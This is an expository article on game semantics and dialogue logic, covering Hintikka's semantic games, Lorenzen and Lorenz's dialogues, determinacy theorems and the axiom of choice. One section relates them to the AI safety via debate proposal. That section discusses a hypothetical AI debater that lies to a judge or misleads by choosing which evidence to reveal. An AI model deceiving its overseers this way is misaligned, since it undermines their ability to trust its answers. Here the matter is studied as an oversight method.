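# Dialogue games in logic and AI safety debate

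## How can a game between two players settle whether a claim is true?

Since the late 1950s, logicians have used two-player games to define when a sentence is true or logically valid. One player defends the sentence and the other attacks it. The sentence counts as true or valid, depending on the game, if the defender can win however the attacker plays. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka developed such games for truth, and the German philosophers Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed them for validity. In 2018, three researchers at OpenAI proposed training AI systems in a similar game. Two systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a person who may understand the subject much less well than they do picks the winner. This method, called AI debate, rests on the hope that the side with the true answer can win.

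### A claim as a game

A doubter and a defender can turn the claim "for every number x there is a number y larger than x" into a game of two moves. The numbers are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The doubter picks a number for x, then the defender sees it and picks a number for y. The defender wins if y is larger than x; otherwise the doubter wins.

Suppose the doubter picks 40 and the defender answers 41. The defender wins, but this proves little, since the doubter might have done better with another number. The claim is true exactly when the defender has a rule that beats every number the doubter could pick, and "add one to whatever the doubter picked" is such a rule.

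If the only numbers are 1, 2 and 3, the same claim becomes false, and the doubter can always win by picking 3. A doubter who picks 1 can still lose, so the defender sometimes wins a play about a false claim. The order of the moves also matters. With "There is a number y larger than every number x", the defender goes first, and the doubter can always win by repeating the defender's number, even when all the numbers are available.

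A *play* is one complete run of a game, from the first move to a win or a loss. A *position* is the list of moves up to some point in a play. A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player's next move for every position the player may face, including those reached by unexpected replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* defines it as a function from positions to moves. A player who follows a *winning strategy* wins every play, whatever the other player does. The two players cannot both have one, because if each followed theirs, both would win the same play.

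The number game is also *zero-sum*. One player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to help the other. It is a game of *perfect information*, meaning that each player knows all earlier moves when choosing the next one. The defender's rule depends on this, because the defender has to see a number before adding one to it.

### Why one of the players can always win

A game is *determined* if one of the two players has a winning strategy. Rock-paper-scissors is not determined, because both players choose at once and every choice has a counter, so neither can force a win. But every two-player game with perfect information, no draws and a fixed limit on the number of moves is determined.

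1. Go to the positions where the play is over. Write on each the name of the player who has won there.
2. Take any position whose possible next positions all have names already. If the player whose turn it is can move to at least one position with their own name on it, write that name. If every move leads to the other player's name, write the other player's name.
3. Repeat this, working backwards. Because no play exceeds the limit, the names eventually reach the opening position.
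4. The player whose name stands on the opening position has a winning strategy: always move to a position with your own name on it. By step 2 there always is one. When the other player moves from such a position, every move leads to another position with the same name, since otherwise the position would have had the other name. So the play never leaves the named player's positions, and it ends at one where that player has won.

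With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the game about "for every x there is a larger y" has nine possible endings. The defender wins three of them (1 then 2, 1 then 3, 2 then 3) and the doubter wins the other six. Working backward from these endings, the defender can win if the doubter picks 1 or 2, because a larger number is available, but loses if the doubter picks 3. The doubter moves first and can pick 3, so the doubter can always win, which means the claim is false. Checking the claim by hand follows the same steps. Looking for one good reply corresponds to "there is", and going through all the doubter's moves corresponds to "for every".

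The proof works only if there is a limit on the length of a play, but a player can have infinitely many moves to choose from. If the players choose from infinitely many numbers, nobody could write out the names one by one, but the rule still determines a name for each position.

In a two-move game, determinacy is little more than a law of logic. Either the defender has a winning reply to every move the doubter can make, or the doubter has a move to which no reply wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) derives this from the law that either a statement or its negation is true (excluded middle). Larson's *A Brief History of Determinacy* (2010) credits the mathematician Stanisław Ulam with the same observation for any fixed number of moves. The claim that one player can win has the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move...".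 Negating it swaps "there is" and "for every" throughout, which gives the claim that the other player can win.

Textbooks usually call the result Zermelo's theorem, after a 1913 paper on chess by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Schwalbe and Walker translated the paper into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and found that it does not use backward induction, the usual name for working backwards from the end of a game. Zermelo addressed slightly different questions, namely what it means for White to be in a winning position and how many moves White then needs to win. He argued that White never needs more moves than there are positions in the game, because a player who meets the same position twice could have played the later continuation the first time. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König pointed out that Black might then have played differently as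 well. László Kalmár, also Hungarian, closed this gap in a paper of 1928/29, and his description of the winning positions is in substance the rule of step 2. The first proof by backward induction seems to Schwalbe and Walker to be the one in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. Larson judges that Zermelo's paper "states indirectly, but does not quite prove" the theorem.

Backward induction starts from the end of a game, so it can't be used when play may go on forever. David Gale and Frank Stewart considered games in which one player, the doubter, can win only by reaching a won position after finitely many moves, while the defender wins by holding out. In 1953 they proved that every such game is determined, meaning that one player has a winning strategy. Suppose the doubter has no winning strategy at the start. Then no move by the doubter can create one, and whenever the defender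 is to move, at least one move leaves the doubter still without one, since otherwise the doubter would already have had one. By always choosing such a move, the defender keeps the doubter from ever reaching a won position, and so wins. The theorem also covers games that always end but have no limit on their length set beforehand. *Gale-Stewart Games* (Joosten, 2026) puts the proof into a form that a computer can check, with finite games as a special case. The theorem does not extend to all infinite games. Using the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, Gale and Stewart constructed one in which neither player has a winning strategy.

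### Truth in a structure and validity

Logicians call a collection of objects, together with the relations among them, a *structure*, and they call the collection itself the *domain*. A sentence like "For every number there is a larger one" is true in some structures and false in others. It was true when the domain was all the numbers and false when the domain was only three of them.

The sentence "if 9 is prime, then 9 is prime" is true even though 9 is not prime, and someone who has never heard of prime numbers can accept it. "9 is prime" is an *atomic sentence*, which means it contains no logical words. Replacing it in both places with any other atomic sentence would leave the whole sentence true. A sentence that is true by its logical form alone is called *valid*.

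Hintikka's semantic game concerns truth in a structure. Its players choose objects from the domain, as the doubter and the defender did, and the facts of the structure determine who wins. Lorenzen and Lorenz's dialogue game concerns validity, and its players have no structure to consult. They take turns attacking and defending statements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*, a player with no move left loses. A thesis is valid if and only if the proponent, the player who states it, has a winning strategy.

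AI debate needs something closer to truth in a structure, because most questions people would ask an AI system are about facts and can't be answered from logical form alone. But nobody can give the players a complete list of the facts, so a judge has to take its place.

### AI debate and its central claim

People can train an AI system by rewarding good answers only as long as they can tell which answers are good, and for hard enough questions they cannot. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes letting a second system point out what is wrong with the first one's answer.

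In a debate, both debaters receive a question and state their answers, which may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each debater for winning. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer without holding a debate.

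Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate has followed one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good. If either debater is weak, a single debate proves little, just as a single play of the number game proved little because the doubter might have been careless.

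In the shortest contested debate, Alice makes a statement x in support of her answer to a question q, and Bob makes a reply y. Write H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge then sides with Alice. She can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is a statement x such that for every reply y the judge still sides with her. It is the number game with the defender moving first, and further statements add further alternations of "there is" and "for every".

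Determinacy therefore carries over, at least to an idealised debate. One of the debaters has a winning strategy if both answers have already been stated, the number of statements is limited, each debater hears everything the other says, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same exchange. But the proof doesn't show that this is the *honest debater*, the one who defends the correct answer with true statements. A fact about numbers decides who wins the number game, but the judge decides who wins a debate, so a liar has a winning strategy if the judge will believe a certain lie whatever the other debater replies.

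AI debate therefore needs a further premise, which is Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They do not claim to have proved this, and they write that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

In some settings, one can show that a lie must fail. Suppose Alice announces how many primes there are below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. She must also announce how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two figures is also false, and Bob says which. Alice must then split that half in the same way, and so on until only one number is left, which the judge can test. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime, and Bob cannot win if Alice's total is correct. This works because every false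 total contains a false part, and the parts shrink until anyone can check them. An argument about whom to interview for a job may not divide this way. Irving and colleagues concede that when a judgement has to weigh several lines of evidence, it is unclear whether focusing on one of them gives the right result in general.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. From six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. It won on 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit. This gives some support to the central claim, but the rules did not let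 either program misreport a pixel. The liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to reveal, while a debater using words has many more ways to mislead.

### Influence and resemblance

The logical games are some sixty years older than AI debate, so they are precursors at least in that sense. They may have influenced AI debate or may only resemble it. Comparing their rules is enough to establish a resemblance, but showing that Irving and colleagues drew on Hintikka or Lorenzen would take evidence of contact, such as a citation, a letter, a shared teacher or a statement by the later authors. Even a very close resemblance does not establish influence. For example, Stefan Banach, Stanisław Mazur and Ulam studied infinite games in Poland around 1930, and Banach wrote down a solution to one of Mazur's problems about them in 1935. Gale and Stewart knew nothing of this work when they took up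 such games, according to Larson, who had this from Gale himself, though someone with only the published work might well suppose they had built on it.

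## How did Hintikka's games define truth?

Before Hintikka, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained "every" and "some" by asking who chooses the object. He did so in an 1898 lecture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. One of his examples was "Man is mortal". Whoever hears this claim may pick any man, and the speaker must give up the claim if that man is not mortal. If the claim is only about some man, the speaker chooses instead. Peirce also saw that whoever chooses last has an advantage, because they know the earlier choices.

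It is unclear how much Hintikka owed to Peirce. Marion and Pietarinen (2013), in *Editors' Introduction*, write that the idea went unnoticed in Peirce's papers until the 1980s, that the American logician Leon Henkin arrived at it independently in the 1950s, and that Hintikka adopted it from Henkin. But Pietarinen (2018), in *To Peirce Hintikka's Thoughts*, adds that by the early 1960s Hintikka had read Peirce's *Collected Papers*, which include the passage about "Man is mortal". This suggests that Hintikka had encountered Peirce's idea, but it does not show that he got the game from there.

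Scholars also disagree about how closely Peirce's account resembles a game. In a 1905 manuscript, Peirce describes two imaginary parties, a "Graphist" who is the author of truth and an "interpreter". Pietarinen reads them as opponents, with the interpreter defending falsity. Cristalli (2020), in *Review of Charles S. Peirce, Logic of the Future*, is more doubtful. She recalls that Risto Hilpinen, who started this line of interpretation in 1982, wrote only that Peirce's language "resembles" the modern one. She also warns that the vocabulary of games brings in a different history. She quotes another text by Peirce in which one man tells another about a house on a road that the second has never travelled. The two are trying to understand each other, not to win. Peirce clearly had the rule about who chooses. But the modern definition of truth also needs winning strategies, and even Pietarinen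 finds those in Peirce only implicitly, as general habits of action.

### Sentences that never end

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski gave what became the standard definition of truth in a structure in the early 1930s. It removes the logical words of a sentence one at a time, from the outside in. "For every x there is a y with x less than y" is true if "there is a y with a less than y" is true for every object a in the structure. That sentence is true for a given a if "a is less than b" is true for some object b. "a is less than b" has no logical words left to remove, so its truth depends only on how the structure orders a and b.

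In a paper for a symposium in Warsaw in September 1959, Henkin considered sentences that this procedure can't handle. They begin with an infinite string of *quantifiers*, the logician's name for "every" and "some":

for every x₀ there is a y₀ such that for every x₁ there is a y₁ such that ... R(x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁, ...).

Here R stands for a relation among all the chosen objects. Removing the quantifiers one at a time would never end. Henkin suggested imagining two people who take turns choosing objects forever, the first picking x₀, the second y₀, the first x₁, and so on. The second person wins if R holds of the whole sequence, and the sentence is true exactly when the second person has a winning strategy. For example, suppose the objects are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and R means that each y is larger than the x just before it. The second person can then win by always adding one to the x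 just chosen.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henkin meant the game only as a metaphor. His official condition was that there are functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, where f₀ gives y₀ from x₀, f₁ gives y₁ from x₀ and x₁, and R holds whatever the x's are. Logicians call these *Skolem functions*, after Thoralf Skolem. Together they form a strategy for the second player, because they give that player's next choice from everything the first player has chosen so far.

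Gale and Stewart showed that in some infinite games neither player has a winning strategy. If truth is defined by such games, an infinite sentence can fail to be true even though the first player has no sure way to refute it. Hintikka avoided this problem by applying the game to ordinary, finite sentences.

### The rules of the semantic game

Hintikka published the paper "Language-Games for Quantifiers" in 1968 and the book *Logic, Language-Games and Information* in 1973. In later books, written or edited with Jack Kulas and Gabriel Sandu, he extended the games to everyday language. In *Game-theoretical semantics*, De Mulder treats definite descriptions (phrases such as "the king") as the model case for this extension.

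A semantic game needs a sentence and a structure. The *verifier* defends the sentence and the *falsifier* tries to refute it. Hintikka thought of the verifier as oneself and of the falsifier as a hostile Nature, whereas Peirce had identified Nature with the author of truth. These are the rules:

| Sentence reached | Who chooses | How the game goes on |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | falsifier | with A or with B, as the falsifier chooses |
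| A or B | verifier | with A or with B, as the verifier chooses |
| every x is such that A(x) | falsifier | with A(a), where a names the object that the falsifier picks |
| some x is such that A(x) | verifier | with A(a), where a names the object that the verifier picks |
| not A | nobody | with A, after the players have swapped roles |
| an atomic sentence | nobody | the play ends; the player in the verifier's role wins if the sentence is true in the structure, and the other player wins if it is false |

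Hintikka added rules for "and" and "or" to Henkin's idea. "A and B" means that every one of the two sentences holds, so the player who chooses for "every" also chooses for "and". In the same way, the player who chooses for "some" also chooses for "or", because "A or B" means that at least one of the two holds. "If A then B" needs no rule of its own, because logicians read it as "not A, or B".

Defending "not A" means attacking A, so the rule for "not" swaps the players' roles. The player who began as verifier now makes the falsifier's choices and wins where the falsifier would have won. A second "not" swaps the roles back.

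The rules work together in a sentence with several logical words, such as "every x is odd or has a larger number y", where the domain is the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The falsifier picks x. If x is 1 or 3, the verifier chooses "x is odd" and wins. If x is 2, the verifier chooses "there is a larger number", picks 3 as y, and wins. The verifier can win whichever x the falsifier picks, so the sentence is true. The verifier's choice has to depend on x, because 2 is not odd and 3 has no larger number in the domain.

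The last rule takes the truth of atomic sentences for granted, so the game doesn't explain what makes 3 less than 5. Tarski's definition has the same limit, since it too builds the truth of longer sentences on atomic facts. A semantic game therefore can't settle a question if the players have no access to the facts its last move depends on.

### Nine facts, three plays

On the same three numbers, the falsifier wins the earlier game about "for every x there is a y with x less than y" by choosing 3. If the word "not" is in front of the whole sentence, the players swap roles before anyone moves. The original verifier then picks 3 and wins, so the negated sentence is true.

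The outcome changes with "for every x there is a y with x less than or equal to y", because the verifier can now win by repeating whatever number the falsifier picked. In this structure, six of the nine atomic sentences of the form "a is less than or equal to b" are true and three are false. A winning strategy for the verifier must succeed in all three plays, one for each number the falsifier may pick. Each play ends by checking one of these nine sentences.

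A strategy for the verifier assigns one of three answers to each of the falsifier's three possible choices, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies. Six of them always win, because the verifier has three winning answers to 1, two to 2 and one to 3, and 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. One of the six is "always pick 3", which the verifier could follow even without seeing the falsifier's choice. If the relation is "less than" instead, none of the 27 always wins, because 3 has no winning answer.

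The three quantities grow at different rates. With a thousand numbers, there are a million atomic facts and the verifier's strategy has to win a thousand plays, but each play still ends at one fact. A single play is therefore very easy to check, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of whether the sentence is true.

The games have also proved useful in teaching. Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy at Stanford wrote Tarski's World, a program in which students play the games, and a team in Omsk independently built a Russian version for schools for gifted children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such programs a very effective way to teach what logical sentences mean.

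### Why the games agree with Tarski's definition

Hintikka's definition of truth agrees with Tarski's for every finite sentence built by the rules above, because the verifier has a winning strategy in the game for such a sentence exactly when the sentence is true by Tarski's definition. The proof starts with atomic sentences and works up to longer ones, assuming at each step that the claim holds for the shorter sentences from which the longer one is built.

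- *Atomic sentences.* There are no moves to make. The verifier wins if the sentence is true and loses if it is false.
- *"A or B".* If the verifier has a winning strategy, it begins by choosing one side, and the rest of it wins the game for that side. That side is then true, and so is "A or B". Conversely, if "A or B" is true, the verifier chooses a true side and goes on with the winning strategy for it.
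- *"Some x is such that A(x)".* The argument is the same, except that the verifier chooses an object.
- *"A and B".* The falsifier may choose either side, so the verifier needs a winning strategy for both. Given one for each, the verifier waits to see which side the falsifier chooses and then plays the strategy for it.
- *"Every x is such that A(x)".* Again the verifier waits. If there is a winning strategy for each A(a), the verifier sees which object a the falsifier picks and plays the strategy that belongs to a.
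- *"Not A".* The verifier now plays the falsifier's part in the game for A. So the verifier can win "not A" exactly when the falsifier has a winning strategy for A.

The last case, negation, also depends on the game being determined, meaning that one of the players has a winning strategy. By Tarski's definition, "not A" is true when A is not true, which by assumption means that the verifier has no winning strategy for A. Every move uses up at least one logical word, so a sentence with ten logical words allows at most ten moves, however many objects the domain contains. A game with such a limit is determined, so if the verifier has no winning strategy for A, the falsifier has one.

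One of the players has a winning strategy in the game for any sentence A. If that player is the verifier, the verifier can choose A in the game for "A or not A". Otherwise the verifier can choose "not A", because negation swaps the players' roles. So "A or not A" is true for every sentence A. This argument shows only that a winning strategy exists, not that anyone could compute it.

### Strategies as functions

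Henkin's functions work for finite sentences too. In the game for "for every x there is a y with x less than y", a strategy for the verifier is a function f that turns the falsifier's x into an answer f(x). To say that the verifier can win is to say:

there is a function f such that for every x, x is less than f(x).

The function f(x) = x + 1 works on the infinite set of numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., but no such function exists on just the numbers 1, 2 and 3. With more quantifiers, each later function depends on more of the falsifier's choices. For "for every x there is a y such that for every z there is a w with R(x, y, z, w)", the verifier needs f(x) to choose y and g(x, z) to choose w. If the sentence contains "or", another function determines which side the verifier chooses.

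Calculus students meet such functions when they prove continuity, and Hintikka compared his games to the definitions used in those proofs. Doubling is continuous at a point a if for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ such that, for every x within δ of a, 2x is within ε of 2a. The falsifier picks ε, the verifier picks δ, and then the falsifier picks x. The textbook proof sets δ = ε/2, which gives the verifier a winning strategy.

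### The dispute over the axiom of choice

In the proof above, the case of "every" tacitly assumes that one winning strategy can be selected for each object before play begins. The verifier has at least one for each object but needs a single strategy for the whole game. If the domain is infinite, there may be no rule for making the selection.

Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem with shoes and socks. The rule "take the left shoe" selects one shoe from each of infinitely many pairs, but no such rule is available for infinitely many pairs of socks if the two socks in each pair can't be told apart. The *axiom of choice* says that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each, so a selection exists even for the socks.

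The proof of determinacy relies on the same assumption when the domain is infinite. In the proof, a player always moves to a position labelled with their own name. If several positions qualify, this rule does not define a strategy, because a strategy must specify a single move.

Any proof that Hintikka's and Tarski's definitions always agree needs the axiom of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that they agree is equivalent to the axiom, given the other standard axioms of set theory. The socks show why agreement implies the axiom. By Tarski's definition, "for every pair there is a sock in it" is true because no pair is empty. A winning strategy for the verifier is a function that names one sock for each pair. So if every sentence that is true by Tarski's definition comes with a winning strategy, the function exists, and the same argument works for any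 collection of non-empty sets. If there were no such function, the verifier would have no winning strategy, and neither would the falsifier, since every pair the falsifier might pick has a sock in it.

According to the encyclopedia, the game definition's agreement with Tarski's depends on the axiom of choice because strategies must be *deterministic*, meaning that they leave the player no options. A *quasistrategy* allows one or more moves at each position, and it is winning if the player wins whichever of them they choose. "Pick either sock" is a winning quasistrategy, and it doesn't require the axiom of choice. If truth means that the verifier has a winning quasistrategy, the game definition agrees with Tarski's whether or not the axiom holds.

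Hintikka rejected this repair. In 1996 he insisted that the correct account of "true" uses deterministic strategies, and he took this to vindicate the axiom of choice. On his view, the truth of "for every x there is a y" consists in the existence of a function that takes each x to a suitable y, so anyone who accepts the sentence as true has accepted the function too. This argument is good for someone who already agrees that the game shows what "true" means, but much weaker for someone who starts from Tarski's definition, which requires only that each pair contain a sock and never mentions a function. Quasistrategies fit the game just as well, so one can accept the game without accepting Hintikka's view.

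For the sentences described so far, a logician who accepts the axiom of choice can ignore the dispute, because the axiom turns any winning quasistrategy into a winning strategy. The dispute is harder to ignore with branching quantifiers, which let one choice depend on some earlier choices and not on others. Forster (2006), in *Deterministic and Nondeterministic Strategies for Hintikka Games in First-Order and Branching-Quantifier Logic*, found that requiring the verifier's strategies to be deterministic changes which of these sentences count as true and which count as valid.

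## How did Lorenzen and Lorenz's dialogues define validity?

Every semantic game is decided by a fact about the structure, but in a dialogue game, at least in the form logicians have studied most, neither player needs to know any facts. This makes dialogue games suitable for testing validity.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea goes back to "Logik und Agon" ("Logic and Contest"), Lorenzen's paper for a philosophy congress in Venice in September 1958. A year later he presented the idea at the Warsaw symposium for which Henkin wrote his paper on infinite sentences.

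### Lorenzen's problem

Lorenzen wanted to say what makes a sentence a proposition, a definite claim that people can argue about. The usual answer, that a proposition is either true or false, helps little in constructive mathematics, where Lorenzen worked, because constructive mathematics accepts only what people can construct or check. By the usual answer, for example, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes must be true or false, but in 1958 nobody had proved or refuted it, and nobody had a procedure that was certain to settle it.

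Provability is no better as a test of whether a sentence is a proposition. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can determine, for all sentences built with "every" and "some", whether logic alone proves them. If a sentence counted as a proposition only when people could settle whether it was provable, many good claims would be excluded.

Lorenzen looked for a property that every proposition has and that people can always check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this search was one of the main reasons he gave up his earlier theory of logic and turned to dialogues. He decided that a sentence is a proposition if there is a game about it in which every play ends after finitely many moves, with a winner anyone can identify. Lorenz called such sentences *dialogue-definite*. Goldbach's conjecture is dialogue-definite. The opponent picks an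 even number, say 100, the proponent answers "3 + 97", and the players check that 3 and 97 are prime. The play then ends, but it doesn't settle whether the proponent could do the same for every even number.

Logicians call such a game *material* because some of its moves depend on what the atomic sentences mean. *Material dialogues for first-order logic in constructive type theory* explains that in Lorenzen's original version, the players settled an atomic sentence by deriving a string of symbols from the rules of a grammar. In his 1961 dissertation, Lorenzen's student Lorenz introduced *formal* dialogues, in which no move depends on the meaning of an atomic sentence. Most later work has dealt with formal dialogues because they are simpler.

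### Attacks and defences

After the proponent states the thesis, every move attacks or defends an earlier statement. Attacking a statement means challenging it in the way its main logical word requires, regardless of what the attacker believes.

| Statement | Attack by the other player | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | asks for the left half or the right half, as the attacker chooses | states that half |
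| A or B | asks which | states A or states B, as the defender chooses |
| A implies B | states A | states B |
| not A | states A | none |
| every x is such that A(x) | chooses a name a | states A(a) |
| some x is such that A(x) | asks for an example | states A(a), where the defender chooses the name a |

For "and", "or", "every" and "some", the same side makes the choice as in Hintikka's games. Both players use the table, so the proponent also attacks the opponent's statements.

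Implication and negation work differently than in Hintikka's semantic games, where "A implies B" was short for "not A, or B" and negation made the players swap roles. In a dialogue, the players keep their roles, and whoever attacks "A implies B" must commit to A by stating it. The other player may then attack A. Attacking "not A" also requires stating A, but there is no defence against this attack. The player who stated "not A" can then win only by attacking A or something else the other player has stated.

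### The rules of play

The table doesn't determine whose turn it is, how often a player may repeat a move, or who wins. Further rules do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them as follows.

- *Start.* The proponent states the thesis. Then the opponent picks a positive whole number, and after that the proponent picks one. This number is the player's *repetition rank*, the number of times that player may attack the same statement.
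- *Order of answers.* The players take turns. A player may answer only the most recent attack that is still unanswered, and may answer it only once.
- *Formal rule.* The proponent may state an atomic sentence only after the opponent has stated it.
- *End.* A player who has to move but has no permitted move loses.

Without the ranks, some plays would never end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one about the thesis "if not every x is such that not A(x), then some x is such that A(x)", where A(x) is atomic. The opponent attacks the thesis by stating its first half, and the proponent attacks that statement by stating "every x is such that not A(x)". The opponent chooses a name a, the proponent states "not A(a)", and the opponent attacks with A(a). The proponent now wants to name a as the example the thesis calls for, but cannot, because the attack on "not A(a)" is more recent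 and has no defence. The proponent can only attack the opponent's first statement again, and the same moves repeat forever. With ranks, the proponent runs out of attacks and loses. A high rank brings little advantage, because a player who can answer an attack once can answer its repetitions the same way.

The formal rule applies only to the proponent, who may state an atomic sentence only if the opponent has already stated it. The opponent may state any atomic sentence, true or false, that an attack or a defence calls for. Since the opponent speaks only in reaction to the proponent, everything the opponent states comes from the thesis, and the proponent cannot rely on outside facts. Krabbe (1985), in *Formal Systems of Dialogue Rules*, describes a variant in which the opponent may attack an atomic sentence, and the proponent wins by replying "You said so yourself!" if the opponent has in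 fact stated it.

A play about "(p and q) implies p", where p and q are atomic and both players have rank 1, goes like this:

1. The proponent states the thesis.
2. The opponent attacks it by stating "p and q".
3. The proponent would like to answer with p, but the opponent has stated only "p and q", not p by itself. So the proponent attacks "p and q" by asking for the left half.
4. The opponent has to state p.
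5. The proponent may now state p as well, which answers the attack made in step 2.

The opponent cannot attack an atomic sentence and has already used the one permitted attack on each of the proponent's other statements. The opponent therefore has no move and loses, although neither player has addressed whether p is true. The opponent never had an alternative, so these moves make up a winning strategy for the proponent.

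### The rule that separates two logics

In a play about "p or not p", the opponent attacks by asking which side the proponent will defend. The proponent cannot choose p, because the opponent has not stated it, and so states "not p". The opponent attacks this by stating p. The proponent would now win by going back to the opponent's question and answering p, but the rule on the order of answers forbids it. The proponent has already answered that question, and the most recent unanswered attack is the one on "not p", which has no defence. The proponent has no move left and loses.

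Suppose instead that players may answer any earlier attack, up to as many times as their rank. A proponent with rank 2 then goes back to the question, states p, and wins. The opponent had no alternative at any step, so the thesis is now valid.

The restricted rule produces *intuitionistic* logic and the relaxed rule produces *classical* logic. Classical logic takes every sentence to be either true or false, which makes "p or not p" valid. Intuitionistic logic defines logical words such as "or" by what it takes to prove sentences containing them. A proof of "A or B" must be a proof of A or a proof of B. For many sentences, nobody has proved either the sentence or its negation, so intuitionistic logic does not treat "p or not p" as valid. The restricted dialogue fits this definition, since a player who first says "not p" and later says "p" has established neither.

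Krabbe turns intuitionistic logic into classical logic by deleting one rule, that a defence may answer only the latest unanswered attack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this restriction as two conditions and shows that classical logic requires freeing the proponent from both. The proponent must answer the same attack twice to win "p or not p", and must answer an old attack while a newer one is open to win "not not p implies p". In the second case, the opponent first attacks by stating "not not p", the proponent attacks that with "not p", and the opponent attacks "not p" with p. The proponent can then answer the opponent's first attack by stating p.

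The thesis "not (p and not p)" is valid in both logics. The opponent attacks it by stating "p and not p". The proponent asks for the left half and gets p, then asks for the right half and gets "not p". The proponent then attacks "not p" by stating p, which the opponent has already conceded, and the opponent has no reply. The proponent has to attack "p and not p" twice, which both sets of rules allow.

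The table of attacks and defences stays the same when the logic changes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that "or" and "not" therefore keep their meaning. But because a small change in the rules leads to classical logic, anyone who hopes to use dialogues to justify intuitionistic logic needs an independent reason for the restriction. Walter Felscher, a German logician, later tried to supply one. Alama (2013), in *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games*, finds that some of the rules still look arbitrary.

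Krabbe observes that letting players take back a statement, within limits, and resume from an earlier position makes no difference to winning strategies, because someone who has a winning strategy can let the other player try again. The relaxed, classical rule helps the proponent more, because the proponent gives a new answer while the opponent remains bound by everything said since the old one. In the play about "p or not p", the proponent wins only because the opponent cannot withdraw the p stated in attacking "not p".

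### Winning a play and having a winning strategy

The thesis "p and (p implies p)" is not valid, since it is false whenever p is false, but the proponent can still win a play about it. If the opponent asks for the right half, the proponent states "p implies p", the opponent attacks with p, and the proponent repeats p and wins. The opponent should ask for the left half instead. The proponent then loses at once, because the formal rule forbids the proponent from stating p before the opponent does.

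A proponent can also lose a play about a valid thesis. The thesis "(p and q) or (p implies p)" is valid because its right half is valid. But if the proponent answers the first attack with "p and q", the opponent can ask for p and win.

The thesis is valid only if the proponent has a winning strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general argument that winning a single play cannot amount to validity, because anyone can determine who won a finished play, but no procedure can determine the validity of every sentence with quantifiers.

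With ranks, every play ends and one of the players always has a winning strategy, as Gale and Stewart's theorem about games suggests, but this doesn't tell us which player. People can check Lorenzen's notion of a proposition because he defined it in terms of individual plays. Validity depends on strategies, and it remains as hard to settle as before.

### How a winning strategy becomes a proof

One can draw a winning strategy for the proponent as a tree. After each move by the opponent, the tree contains one reply. After each move by the proponent, it contains a branch for every reply the opponent could make. For "(not p or q) implies (p implies q)" it begins with a single line of moves:

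1. The proponent states the thesis.
2. The opponent attacks it with "not p or q".
3. The proponent answers "p implies q".
4. The opponent attacks this with p.
5. The proponent attacks "not p or q" by asking which.

The opponent now has a choice, so the tree divides. If the opponent states "not p", the proponent attacks it with p, which the opponent stated in step 4. If the opponent states q, the proponent repeats q in answer to step 4. The proponent wins on both branches, although a single play would contain only one of them.

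This tree is almost a *tableau*, a kind of proof that the Dutch logician Evert Beth introduced in 1955. A tableau proves a thesis by showing that assuming it is false leads to a contradiction in every case. Logicians write F before a sentence assumed to be false and T before one assumed to be true, then break the sentences into simpler ones step by step. When a step leaves two possibilities, the tableau splits into two branches. A branch *closes* when the same sentence appears on it with both T and F. If every branch closes, the thesis cannot be false.

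To turn the strategy into a tableau, write F before everything the proponent states and T before everything the opponent states, and delete the questions:

| Tableau line | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| F: (not p or q) implies (p implies q) | thesis |
| T: not p or q | opponent's attack |
| F: p implies q | proponent's answer |
| T: p | opponent's attack |
| left branch: T: not p, then F: p | closes, because T: p stands above |
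| right branch: T: q, then F: q | closes, because q has both signs |

Every branch of a winning strategy for the proponent ends with the proponent stating an atomic sentence. The formal rule requires the opponent to have stated that sentence already, so it appears with both T and F, which is why both branches close.

When the proponent states "every x is such that not A(x)", the opponent may choose any of infinitely many names, and the proponent's strategy must cover every choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough to keep the branch of the tree on which the opponent chooses a name that has not come up before. Nothing said so far distinguishes a new name from the others, so the replies that work for it work for all of them. Mathematicians reason the same way when they begin a proof with "let x be any number".

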